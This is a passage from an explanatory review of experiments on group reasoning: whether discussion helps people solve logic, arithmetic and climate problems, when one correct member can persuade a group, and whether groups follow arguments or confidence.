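All these figures depend on treating E and 7 as the right answer, which some psychologists dispute. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) argued that people doing the selection task choose cards the way they look for evidence in everyday life, by picking whatever is likely to be most informative. By that standard, E and 4 can be a sensible choice.

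Suppose a doctor suspects that everyone with a certain rare gene develops a certain rare disease. She would want to test people with the gene, which corresponds to turning over the E, and people with the disease, which corresponds to turning over the 4. If many people with the disease had the gene, it would be a strange coincidence unless the two were connected. Testing healthy people corresponds to turning over the 7. A healthy person with the gene would refute her theory, but hardly any healthy people have the gene whether the theory is true or false, so she would nearly always learn nothing.

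This reasoning suits testing a theory about a large population better than testing a rule about four cards on a table, where the 4 cannot break the rule and even numbers are not rare. Oaksford and Chater answer that people bring habits to the laboratory from ordinary life, and that the things a rule mentions are usually rare there.

If that is correct, a person who chooses E and 4 may be reasoning well but understanding the question differently from the experimenter. Discussion might then help mainly by leading people to the experimenter's reading. Moshman and Geil's students changed their answers almost entirely in one direction, so the arguments for E and 7 seem to have convinced them. But the selection task cannot show how much of the gain comes from better logic and how much from a new understanding of the question. Problems with undisputed answers are better for judging how much discussion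 improves reasoning.

### A problem about the climate

Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, used such a problem, the climate stabilization task. Human activity adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and oceans and plants remove some of it. Emissions are currently about twice the amount absorbed, so the concentration rises. The task is to decide what must happen to emissions for the concentration to level off.

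Emissions have to fall until they equal absorption, but many people answer that they only have to level off. Emissions that level off above absorption keep adding to the total, just as a bath keeps filling if the tap runs steadily at twice the rate of the drain. The correct answer follows from simple arithmetic, and a person who understands it can explain it to others.

The researchers gave 141 students and staff at an Australian university four graphs and asked which one would stabilize the concentration. Everyone chose a graph alone and wrote a short explanation. For the next ten minutes, 21 people reconsidered their answers alone, while 20 pairs and 20 groups of four discussed theirs in an anonymous text chat. Each pair or group had to agree on a graph.

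The people who worked alone did no better after ten more minutes, with 38 percent correct both times. The researchers had told them to question their assumptions, but 80 percent typed nothing. Among members of the groups of four, 41 percent chose the right graph at first, and 75 percent of the groups chose it after their discussion. The pairs went from 53 to 65 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

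A group of four has more chances than one person to include somebody who knows the answer, so the comparison between 75 and 38 percent exaggerates the groups' advantage. The researchers also asked members afterwards which graph they would have chosen themselves, which is a fairer measure of how much individuals gained. Sixty-one percent of those in groups of four picked the right one, 20 percentage points more than at the start. The gap between 61 and 75 percent also suggests that some members went along with a group answer they did not accept.

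Fifteen of the 20 groups had a correct member at the start, and 13 of these gave the right answer. Two of the five groups without a correct member also did. In another group, a member claimed that the concentration would fall if emissions came close to absorption, and two others explained why it would go on rising. Xie and colleagues argue that having a correct member cannot fully explain the groups' success, because just as many pairs had one and the pairs did less well. But only two more groups than pairs succeeded, which is too small a difference to support the argument. Participants could also read each other's written explanations, which might have helped even without a discussion.

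Like the DeliData groups, the groups in this experiment communicated only by text, but they still improved a good deal. Communicating only by text therefore doesn't prevent a large gain, at least on a problem that four in ten people can already solve. These groups had a little more time than those in DeliData and had to agree, and either condition may have helped them.

### Smaller gains on syllogisms

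Groups had a much smaller advantage when Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students to judge whether syllogisms were valid. Each student or group judged eight arguments, half of them valid. The 119 students who worked alone got 5.70 right on average, compared with 6.07 for the 120 who worked in groups of three to five. The evidence for an overall difference is weaker than it appears in the paper, because the statistical test counted every group member as a separate case even though each group gave only one set of answers.

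Groups did better than individuals only on valid syllogisms. They judged 81 percent of the valid syllogisms correctly, compared with 68 percent for individuals. On the invalid ones they scored 70 percent, slightly below the individuals' 74 percent. They did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "No writer is an actress; some famous women are actresses; therefore ..." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could also hold if every writer were a famous woman who did not act.

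To reject this argument, somebody has to imagine such a case. If everyone in the group already believes the conclusion, nobody has much reason to try. The result therefore fits the theory's prediction that people examine an argument carelessly when they agree with its conclusion. It also shows that discussion doesn't always help much, even when a problem has a provable answer.

*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) reported similar gains on a subject that people feel strongly about. In one sample, 111 students worked on syllogisms with conclusions for or against abortion. They scored 67 percent alone, 77 percent in groups, and 73 percent when they worked alone again afterwards. On syllogisms about ordinary facts, another 115 students went from 71 percent alone to 78 percent in groups. But 92 percent of the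 students in the first sample supported abortion rights, so most groups contained little disagreement on the issue, and the study provides little evidence about how opponents reason together.

### Recognising false news

Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, tested whether discussion helps people judge if news stories are true, even though group members usually cannot prove to one another that a story is false. The final sample was 111 students, who met by video call in groups of three. Each student first read two true and two false stories alone and rated on a six-point scale how likely each was to be true. One false story claimed that a Covid vaccine contained formaldehyde, and the other that mammograms raise the risk of thyroid cancer.

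The students then considered each story again, discussing two of them for six minutes each and writing down their own arguments about the other two. Afterwards they rated every story privately, so they did not have to agree with their group.

For false stories that the students had discussed, average accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 out of six. For those they had only written about, it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be chance. For true stories, it fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. Discussion may have made people more suspicious of news in general without making them much better at telling true stories from false ones. Carbone and colleagues point out that a weak argument can be enough to raise doubts about a story, while confirming one usually requires facts that the group doesn't have.

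Some of the results are hard to explain by conformity. Of the 45 students whose two partners had started out more accurate than they were, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners had started out less accurate, only 16 got worse. In four groups, all three members had believed the false story before discussing it, yet 5 of these 12 students judged it false afterwards. Students who had discussed a false story also did better on the next one, which they considered alone. They may have learned something they could use again, although becoming more suspicious in general would have the same effect.

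The experiment used only four stories, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and the difference between discussing and writing was barely statistically significant. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more stories, it is only suggestive evidence that discussion also helps with questions that have no provable answer.

### What people expect from groups

People do not seem to expect discussion to help as much as it does. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (2015), Mercier, Trouche and colleagues ran six studies in which participants solved the selection task and then estimated how well individuals and groups would do on it. Samples of Americans, Indians, Japanese people and European managers all underestimated how much groups improve, as did a sample of psychologists who study reasoning.

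Participants still underestimated groups after the researchers had explained the right answer, and even after solving the problem in a group themselves. According to Mercier and colleagues, this could lead people to use discussion too little in schools, workplaces and political assemblies. How badly people underestimate groups depends on which groups they are judging. A prediction that a third of people would solve the puzzle after discussing it would be far too low for Moshman and Geil's students, but almost exactly right for the participants in DeliData.

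## What decides whether one correct member is enough?

A group can get a problem wrong even when one of its members has the right answer. To find out when this happens, psychologists compare members' answers before a discussion with the group's answer afterwards. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis introduced a general method for this, the theory of social decision schemes, which are rules that predict a group's answer from its members' initial answers.

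A group of six has seven possible starting points, from no correct members to six. A scheme gives the probability that the group will end up correct from each one. Researchers work out what share of groups should begin at each starting point, multiply that share by the matching probability, and add up the results. The total is the share of groups that should succeed, which they can compare with the share of real groups that do.

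Three schemes are especially common. In the table, n is the number of members and p is each member's probability of being correct beforehand. The last column applies the formulas to six people who each have a 21 percent chance of being correct.

| Scheme | The group is correct if | Probability of a correct group | Six members, p = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | at least one member is correct | 1 − (1 − p)^n | 76% |
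| Truth-supported wins | at least two members are correct | 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1) | 37% |
| Majority wins | more than half are correct | the sum, over every k above n/2, of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) | 2% |

Each member is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the first formula subtracts (1 − p)^n, the probability that all n are wrong. Under truth wins, the group fails only in that case. Under truth-supported wins, it also fails when exactly one member is correct, so the second formula subtracts that probability too. In the third, C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. All three formulas assume that members reach their first answers independently.

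### What the selection-task groups show

The groups that David Moshman and Molly Geil studied allow a rough test of truth wins. In ten of them, members answered the selection task alone before the discussion, and 12 of the 57 students (21 percent) were correct. With an average of 5.7 members per group, about 74 percent of such groups would succeed under truth wins (1 − 0.79^5.7), and 80 percent of the ten groups did.

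Ten groups are enough to cast serious doubt on the other two schemes. If "truth-supported wins" were right and each group had a 37 percent chance of success, eight or more of the ten would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But ten groups are too few to show that "truth wins" is exactly right, because eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

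The other ten groups discussed the puzzle from the start, so their members' initial answers are unknown. The best available estimate of p might seem to be 9.4 percent, the success rate of students who worked alone. With 5.4 members per group, truth wins then predicts that 41 percent of the groups would succeed, but 70 percent did. These groups seem to have done better than their best members could have done alone.

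However, the 9.4 percent is only three people out of 32. If the students in these groups were as good at the puzzle as the 57 who answered before their discussion, truth wins would predict 72 percent, almost exactly what happened. Combining both sets of students gives a prediction of 63 percent. Even if 41 percent is the right prediction, seven or more successes would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that groups did better than truth wins predicts.

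A scheme can also predict the right total while being wrong about individual groups. In the climate experiment by Xie and colleagues, truth wins predicts exactly how many groups of four succeeded, but only because two groups succeeded without a correct member and two failed despite having one.

"Truth wins" fits the DeliData results much less well, because a lone correct member usually failed to persuade anyone. DeliData's participants had the same kind of puzzle as Moshman and Geil's students, so the problem alone can't determine whether one correct member is enough.

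### The four conditions

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable. When all four hold, a single correct member should be able to convince the rest, a pattern known as "truth wins". If any condition is not met, one correct member may not be enough.

For one correct member to be enough, the group must first agree on a system for reaching answers, such as arithmetic or logic. On the selection task, a correct member can't prove that the 4 card can't break the rule to someone who thinks the rule also requires a vowel behind every even number.

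The members also need enough information to work out the answer. If the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick didn't mention that Patrick is unmarried, someone might say "yes" and happen to be right, but she couldn't prove it.

The third condition is that the members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it, because a correct member's proof won't help if nobody else can follow it. Anyone who can add can check that the ball costs five cents. Probability is harder, and even the trained experts failed on one problem in the study by Marcoci and colleagues.

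Finally, the correct member must have the ability, the motivation and the time to explain the answer. Someone who guessed correctly can't explain why the answer is right. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) warn that this can distort experiments with multiple-choice problems, because when a lucky guesser persuades no one, "truth wins" appears to have failed. They also cite evidence that the only member with the right answer may keep it to themselves if they are unsure of it. At work, people may also stay quiet because they care more about pleasing the boss than about being right.

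This last condition may explain some of the poor results in DeliData, where discussions were short and some participants stayed silent. It is hard to check because researchers usually record people's answers before and after a discussion but not what they say during it. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions, because so few studies have observed the discussions directly.

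A skilled member can sometimes make an answer easier to recognise. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. At a meeting, Feynman squeezed a sample of the booster rockets' joint seal material in a clamp and put it in ice water. It stayed compressed for a while, so everyone could see, without following an engineering argument, that it would not seal a joint in the cold.

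Niccum's article describes a study in which Bryan Bonner and colleagues turned the four conditions into a questionnaire. They wrote 42 statements, such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do", and kept the 12 that best matched the conditions. About 200 people then used these to rate a team they had worked in. The questionnaire may help a team notice which condition it lacks, but people's memories of past projects can't show that meeting that condition would have led to a better decision.

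### From arithmetic to taste

Laughlin and Ellis proposed that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to have it at the start for the group to adopt it. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, rank answers to algebra problems among the easiest to demonstrate, along with answers to "Eureka" problems, which seem obviously right once somebody says them. They rank mock jury verdicts and answers to questions of attitude among the hardest.

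"Truth wins" fits best at the top of the scale. On questions of vocabulary and general knowledge, Laughlin and other researchers have usually found that "truth-supported wins" fits better. Suppose one member of a group says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the others think it is Sydney. She can't derive the answer from anything the group already accepts, so she can only say that she remembers it. If a second member also remembers Canberra, the rest have a better reason to give way, because two people are less likely than one to have made the same mistake.

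On matters of taste and judgment, groups mostly follow the majority. Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority* notes that a majority rule can reproduce the results of many group experiments, except those on mathematical and logical problems. Following the majority is often sensible when nobody can prove which answer is right. *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* reports simulations of nine decision rules, in which choosing the most popular answer worked about as well as averaging everyone's judgments, though averaging takes much more effort.

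The value of majority voting depends on how often people are right to begin with. If each of five members has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the majority is correct 68 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, it is correct only 32 percent of the time, so majority voting can also amplify a common error.

Some problems have answers that are hard to prove right but easy to prove wrong. In rule induction, people see examples that fit a hidden rule and try to work out what it is. If the examples are the three of diamonds and the eight of hearts, a member can refute "diamonds only" by pointing to the heart. But she can't prove that the rule is "red cards", because "cards below nine" fits just as well.

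*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately on induction problems. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second-best at finding correct ones. This is what one would expect if a member can expose an error alone but needs a second member to establish that a rule is correct.

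### Can a group beat its best member?

"Truth wins" predicts that a group will do as well as its best member would have done alone. Many groups fall short. *Does truth win when teams reason strategically?* (Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach, 2013) cites experiments on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Teams of two or three made the mistake less often than individuals, but more often than they would have if the best member had always prevailed. The correct answer follows from a basic law of probability, so a provable answer does not guarantee that truth wins.

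The best evidence that groups can exceed their best member comes from a code-breaking task that Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues introduced in 2002. In a letters-to-numbers problem, the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and solvers try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then propose a value for one letter, such as A = 1, and learn whether it is right.

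Solvers learn far more from some sums than from others. If A + B = F, they learn little more than that A and B add up to less than ten. But the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters and is told "DG" knows that D is 4 and G is 5. Someone who sees this can explain it to the others in a sentence.

To make the comparison fair, researchers compare each group of three with the best of three people who worked alone. This standard is demanding because they pick the best person after seeing the scores, so luck helps decide who counts as best. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment in which individuals and groups of two to five each solved two problems. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals and proposed more complex sums. They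 also did better than pairs, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found much the same with 90 students in Chicago. Thirty worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in threes. The researchers allowed ten trials and counted a failure as 11. The threes needed 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. The pairs needed 8.9, the same as the best of two. Sixty percent of individuals and 53 percent of pairs repeated a sum they had already tried, sometimes in a different form, compared with 20 percent of threes. With ten groups of three, this last difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the threes were better at catching one another's mistakes.

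A group can beat its best member without any special group ability if the problem has several steps. Suppose a problem has three steps, and each person has an even chance of getting each step right. A person working alone solves the whole problem one time in eight, and the best of three people working alone does so 33 percent of the time. But if the three work together and accept the right answer to a step whenever at least one of them has it, they get each step right seven times in eight and solve the whole problem 67 percent of the time. On a problem with only one step, the group would have no such advantage over its best member.

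If this explanation is right, the advantage should grow with the number of steps. Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested something close to this with the race game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins. If the target is 8, the first player should open with 3. Whatever her opponent adds, the total will then be between 4 and 7, and she can reach 8 on her next turn. If the target is 29, she has to reach 4, 9, 14, 19 and 24, which she must work out backwards from 29.

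Twenty-one students played 12 games alone against a computer, while 12 pairs played the same games and discussed their moves by text chat. Individuals won 41 percent of their games and pairs won 58 percent. The researchers then simulated pairs by drawing individuals at random and giving each pair its better member's result. The simulated pairs won 48 percent, so the real pairs did better than the "truth wins" model predicts. Pairs can therefore sometimes beat their better member, although they did not on letters-to-numbers problems.

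As expected, the real pairs beat the simulated ones only in the medium and long games. But the real pairs won every short game, which left little room for an advantage there. Long games remained difficult. When the target was 29, no individual won, and the pairs won only 3 of 24 games.

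## Do groups follow the best argument or the most confident member?

When a correct member persuades a group, the others may have understood her argument, or they may have deferred to her because she sounded confident. The argumentative theory depends on listeners responding to the argument. If they deferred to confidence, a confident member who was wrong would persuade them just as easily.

Deferring to confidence can still be sensible. Suppose Ava and Ben are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has tried both and much prefers the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds more confident than Ben, it makes sense for him to go along with her, even if she never gives her reason. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating a speaker's confidence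 as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic works when people sound about as confident as their knowledge justifies and want the same outcome. A used-car dealer's confidence should count for much less, because he gains from the sale whether or not the car is good.

In 2014, Trouche and colleagues worked out where the two explanations make different predictions. If groups succeed because of arguments, a good argument should persuade people even in print, when they can't tell how confident its author was. People who have followed the argument should sometimes be able to solve a new problem with the same structure (a transfer problem). A member with the right answer should also usually prevail even when someone else is more confident.

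Correct members could be more confident on average whether groups follow the best argument or the most confident member, so we can't tell which they follow from their success alone. If groups succeed because of confidence, the most confident people should be the hardest to persuade, and the most confident member should prevail whether she is right or wrong. Members who only defer to her would not learn how to solve a new problem.

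### Arguments in print

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar problems. After each answer, they read a short printed argument that the researchers had taken from earlier participants and lightly edited. One argument for five cents showed that the prices add up, while one for ten cents rested on the usual mistake of pricing the bat at a dollar. None of the arguments contained phrases that signal confidence or doubt, such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". This mattered because Pulford and colleagues later found that people convey confidence about as well by instant message as face to face.

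Students with a wrong answer switched on 18 of the 40 occasions when they read an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched.

The difference between 18 and zero probably exaggerates how well people judge arguments. People who answer five cents have probably already considered and rejected ten cents, so the argument for ten cents tells them nothing new. The students who switched may also have checked the new answer themselves without needing the argument. This can't be ruled out, because no group saw the answer without an argument. In either case, the students were not responding to anyone's confidence.

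A larger online experiment used the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the participant could justify it. Of 215 participants, 19 passed this test and 166 gave the usual wrong answer, that nobody can tell. After reading an argument for the right answer, 65 of the 166 (39 percent) switched, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 switched to the wrong answer.

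Trouche and colleagues checked whether they had simply picked an unusually good argument. They repeated the experiment with five arguments for the right answer, drawn at random from those that participants had written, and 41 of 83 people switched.

They also checked whether people were responding to the wording without following the logic. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer is then "cannot be determined", because that depends on whether Linda is married. Participants read the old argument for "yes" alongside the one for "cannot be determined", and only 1 of the 26 who had answered correctly switched. When other participants read the same two arguments with the original question, 21 of the 50 who had been wrong switched to "yes". People therefore noticed whether the argument fitted the question. This was a fairly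 easy test, though, because the old argument was about a married person looking at an unmarried one, which plainly didn't match the new question.

### Do confident people resist?

Participants in the online experiment rated their confidence before they read the argument. Many people are very sure of their answers to such puzzles, so the researchers extended the scale to "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about". More than a third of those with the usual wrong answer chose this top rating.

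Confidence did not make people with the usual wrong answer harder to persuade. Of the more confident half, 42 percent switched, compared with 36 percent of the less confident half, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who rated their own reasons more highly were more likely to switch (46 percent, compared with 30 percent of the others). A smaller repeat of the experiment found a similar gap, but that gap could have been due to chance.

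Trouche and colleagues suggest that some people saw the point at once, before they could think of objections, so the result may not extend to contested subjects like the death penalty.

### Arguments in discussion

In a discussion, unlike in print, people can question an argument and hear how confident the speaker is. To study both influences together, the researchers gave the same puzzle to 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. The students solved it alone, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons, then discussed it in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students in 22 groups included in the analysis, 22 percent were correct alone and 63 percent were correct after the discussion.

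Eleven of these groups contained a correct member at the start, and all eleven adopted the right answer, as "truth wins" predicts. In five of them, one student convinced the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer even though no member had started with it.

In four of the eleven groups, the correct member was not the most confident one. If groups followed their most confident member, these four should have gone wrong, but none did. The count rises to six if confidence is measured by how highly students rated their reasons. The numbers are small, but the results all favour the argument explanation.

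The perfect score depends partly on the researchers' decision to leave out a twelfth group, which also had a correct member but gave a different answer. Its members had argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since a widower or somebody in a civil union may not clearly be either. This is a reasonable objection to the puzzle, and the group seems to have understood the logic. Counting this group as a failure would change the score from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12.

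### Solving a new problem

People might accept a right answer in a discussion without understanding it, so the students then worked alone on two new problems. In one, the person on the second floor has no dog, the person on the fourth floor has one, and the question is whether someone without a dog lives directly below someone with a dog. The answer is yes, whether or not the person on the third floor has a dog. The other problem looked much the same, but the correct answer was that there was no way to tell, so a student who had only learned to answer "yes" would get it wrong.

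Thirty-nine percent of the students solved both new problems. Practice alone can't easily explain this, because success depended heavily on whether a student's group had found the right answer during the discussion. Of the 55 students whose groups had found it, 31 solved both problems, compared with only 3 of the 32 whose groups had not.

Some of the 31 didn't need the discussion, because 19 of the 55 students had already solved the original puzzle alone. But even if all 19 also solved the new problems, at least 12 of the remaining 36 must have solved them too. These students had probably learned the reasoning from their groups. The other 24 students failed at least one of the new problems. They may have followed the argument without being able to use it again, or just gone along with the group.

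### Ten-year-olds and the stamp collector

Children might rely more on confidence than adults do, since they have had less practice at explaining themselves. Trouche and colleagues tested 151 French children, about ten years old, on three arithmetic problems. In one, a girl's favourite book is 33rd from the left on a shelf and 44th from the right, and the children had to work out how many books there are. The right answer is 76, but a tempting answer is 77, which counts the favourite book twice. In another, three birds take 30 minutes to fly around a mountain, and the children had to say how long four birds would take, which is also 30 minutes.

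On these two problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member. In 12 of the 15, no correct child was the single most confident member, but the right answer still prevailed in 11 of those 12.

Results differed on the third problem. A collector buys a stamp for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. He pays 140 euros and receives 160, so he makes 20. Many people answer 10, because buying the stamp back for 10 euros more than he sold it for looks like a loss that cancels his first profit. The right answer won out in only 8 of 13 groups with a correct member, and in 4 of the 7 where no correct child was the single most confident member. Johnson and Torcivia (1967) had found something similar among pairs of adults, using a version about trading a horse.

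A child who knows the answer can add up the money, but this doesn't show the others what is wrong with their own reasoning. The imaginary loss seems to arise because the same stamp changes hands twice. In a study by Sander and Mathieu (2005), 46 percent of undergraduates gave the tempting wrong answer when the same object was sold twice, compared with 12 percent when there were two different objects. To win the argument, a child may therefore have to explain the mistake as well as prove the right answer.

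The children also tried new versions of the problems afterwards. Those whose group had heard the right answer succeeded 44 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the problem, compared with 55 to 57 percent for children who had instead heard the researcher explain the solution. The comparison probably makes discussion look a little more effective than it was, because it leaves out groups in which nobody had the right answer and so includes a larger share of children who could already solve the problem.

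### Evidence that confidence matters

Other experiments on problems with provable answers have found a larger role for confidence. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Trouche and colleagues, who report these figures, do not say how often the other member was right. If both members were wrong, the pair had no correct argument to follow, so its choice cannot show whether a good argument can overcome confidence.

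Still, Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence predicted a person's influence better on intellective tasks, where people can prove their answers, than on judgmental ones. This is surprising if arguments matter most where proof is possible.

Aramovich and Larson found that people with correct answers tended to be more confident, but once discussion was involved, confidence had more effect than correctness on which answer people favoured. Confidence also mattered when a lone correct member was unsure and kept quiet, because the others never heard that member's argument. The students in Neuchâtel had written down their reasons before the discussion, which may have made the unsure ones more willing to speak.

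Aramovich and Larson also found that correct members were more likely to demonstrate their solution when they were in the minority than in the majority. This fits the argumentative theory well, since people apparently take the trouble to give reasons when they expect others to disagree.

### Can lucky guesses explain the difference?

Trouche and colleagues' warning about lucky guesses applies here too, because they can make confidence look more important than it is. Suppose 100 people answer a question with five options. Twenty understand it, 30 choose a tempting wrong answer, and 50 guess at random. About ten of the guessers will be right, so about a third of the people with the correct answer will have no argument for it. If these unsure guessers persuade hardly anyone, researchers may blame their lack of confidence instead of their lack of an argument.

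Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a sound justification. But guessing can't explain why, on the stamp problem, 5 of the 13 groups that included a child counted as correct still ended up wrong, because those children had all justified their answers.

Trouche and colleagues reply that in such cases the right answer was too hard to demonstrate. This explanation fits well with a physics problem used by Levin and Druyan (1993), on which discussion made children's answers worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which the 13-year-olds had presumably never learned, so the best argument they could follow may well have been for the wrong answer.

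The stamp problem is harder to explain in this way, because it needs only addition and subtraction. Before the experiment, one would have expected a child with the right answer to be able to prove it to the others. The researchers offered their explanation only after seeing the results. If people call a problem hard to demonstrate whenever the confident member wins, no result could count against the argument explanation. For a fairer test, researchers could first measure how many people a printed argument persuades on each problem, then use those figures to predict how often correct but unsure members will prevail in discussion.

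The results from Paris and Neuchâtel show that people can follow a good argument against a more confident opponent, and that they usually do when the proof is short and clear. Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, so we can't infer from their results how often this happens in ordinary discussions.

### What the chat transcripts add

Transcripts might show more directly what changes people's minds. In *What makes you change your mind?*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) studied 50 of the DeliData conversations about the selection task and identified 262 changes of mind, defined as points where a participant proposed different cards from before. They assumed that each change was caused by the last message from somebody else, and trained computer models to pick out these messages.

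The researchers used a score that rises when a model finds more of the right messages and wrongly marks fewer others. Marking every message scored 0.07. The best model that used only the text scored 0.23, and adding the timing of messages and the cards proposed raised this to 0.25. A model that used only the timing and the cards scored 0.21, so the rest of the wording helped only a little.

In a few examples the researchers examined, the best model gave weight to words such as "odd" and "turn", which people use when they argue about the cards. This is weak evidence that arguments cause the changes. The method of labelling causes is also crude. In one conversation, the supposed causes include a message that only asks the others what their answer was.

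The study examined what comes before a change of mind, but not who changes, and it did not measure confidence. The earlier counts from DeliData are more useful for seeing who changes. Groups seldom talked correct members out of their answers, but a lone correct member usually failed to persuade anyone. Some of these lone members may have guessed correctly by luck. A person choosing cards at random would pick the right pair one time in 16, or about 6 percent, and only 11 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants were right at the start.

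### When there is little to argue about

Confidence should matter more when people can't easily put their reasons into words. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people watched two displays, each containing six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had a slightly different contrast, and they had to say which display contained it. If the partners disagreed, they talked it over and chose together. They couldn't prove what they had seen, but they could say how sure they were. Their joint decisions were more accurate than those of the better partner alone.

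Asher Koriat (2012) showed that people can gain in this way without any discussion. He paired participants who had worked separately and, for each question, took the more confident person's answer. On ordinary questions about pictures and general knowledge, this method did better than the more accurate member of each pair. On questions that most people get wrong, it did worse than the less accurate member, because the people who get those questions wrong tend to be the more confident ones.

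Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, then tested real pairs. Forty pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and another forty judged statements about geography. When partners disagreed, they moderately favored the more confident partner's answer, adopting it 58 percent of the time for the lines and 65 percent for the geography.

Discussion raised the pairs' share of correct answers from 79 to 89 percent on geography questions that most people get right, but lowered it from 34 to 21 percent on misleading questions, which most people get wrong. One misleading question was whether Lima is west of Miami. It isn't, but someone can argue that it is because Lima is on the Pacific coast and Miami on the Atlantic side, and a partner without a map may have no reply. When the students answered the misleading questions alone again after the discussion, only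 26 percent of their answers were correct, and they had become more confident.

For both kinds of question, discussion had a larger effect than adopting the more confident partner's answer would have had. Koriat suggests that the partners' arguments may explain the extra effect. If so, people were still responding to arguments, but on the misleading questions the more convincing arguments were for the wrong answer.

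People also seem to consider how far they can trust a partner's confidence. In *Does interaction matter?* (2014), Bang and colleagues compared discussion with a rule of always taking the more confident partner's answer on a visual task. The rule was as accurate as discussion when the partners were about equally reliable. When one was more reliable, discussion did better, because partners considered how believable each other's confidence was.

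## Can a correct but counterintuitive answer spread from person to person?

A person who learns in a discussion that the ball costs five cents can convince other people, who may convince others in turn. But people usually change what they hear before they pass it on, and the changes tend to make it more intuitive. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) describes experiments with stories about bloodletting, the old practice of drawing blood to treat illness. People remembered the stories better when the cut was on the part of the body that hurt, and less intuitive stories drifted towards more intuitive versions.

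Yet some very counterintuitive ideas have spread widely. Most people now believe that the earth goes round the sun, although they see the sun move and cannot feel the earth moving. This is harder to explain than belief in ghosts, which are memorable because they are invisible but easy to imagine because they think much as people do.

Researchers who study cultural evolution, including Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, have suggested that people copy prestigious individuals and then the majority. These habits could spread almost any belief, however strange. Claidière and colleagues object that Galileo, Newton and Einstein began in a minority and owed their prestige largely to their theories. They propose that people accepted such ideas because the arguments for them were good, and tested this with two puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and one about Paul, Linda and Patrick.

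### Spreading through a classroom

The first study used 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 classes of 11 to 25 people. The students first worked alone, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then once a minute for four minutes. In six classes, they then discussed the puzzle with up to eight people sitting around them and tried to get the whole class to agree. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

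Claidière and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a correct answer changed each minute. The table shows the percentages of correct answers that their estimates imply for a typical class.

| Puzzle and condition | First answer | Last answer alone | After 1 minute together | After 5 minutes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, discussion | 15% | 47% | 81% | 99% |
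| Bat and ball, silence | 13% | 38% | 43% | 58% |
| Paul and Linda, discussion | 23% | 6% | 22% | 92% |
| Paul and Linda, silence | 22% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

During discussion, the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 2.5 every minute on both the bat and ball puzzle and the Paul and Linda puzzle. In the silent classes, they rose by about 16 percent a minute on the bat and ball and 2 percent on Paul and Linda, and either rise could be due to chance. Students working alone did worse on Paul and Linda as time passed, probably because many first guessed among the three options and then settled on the tempting wrong one.

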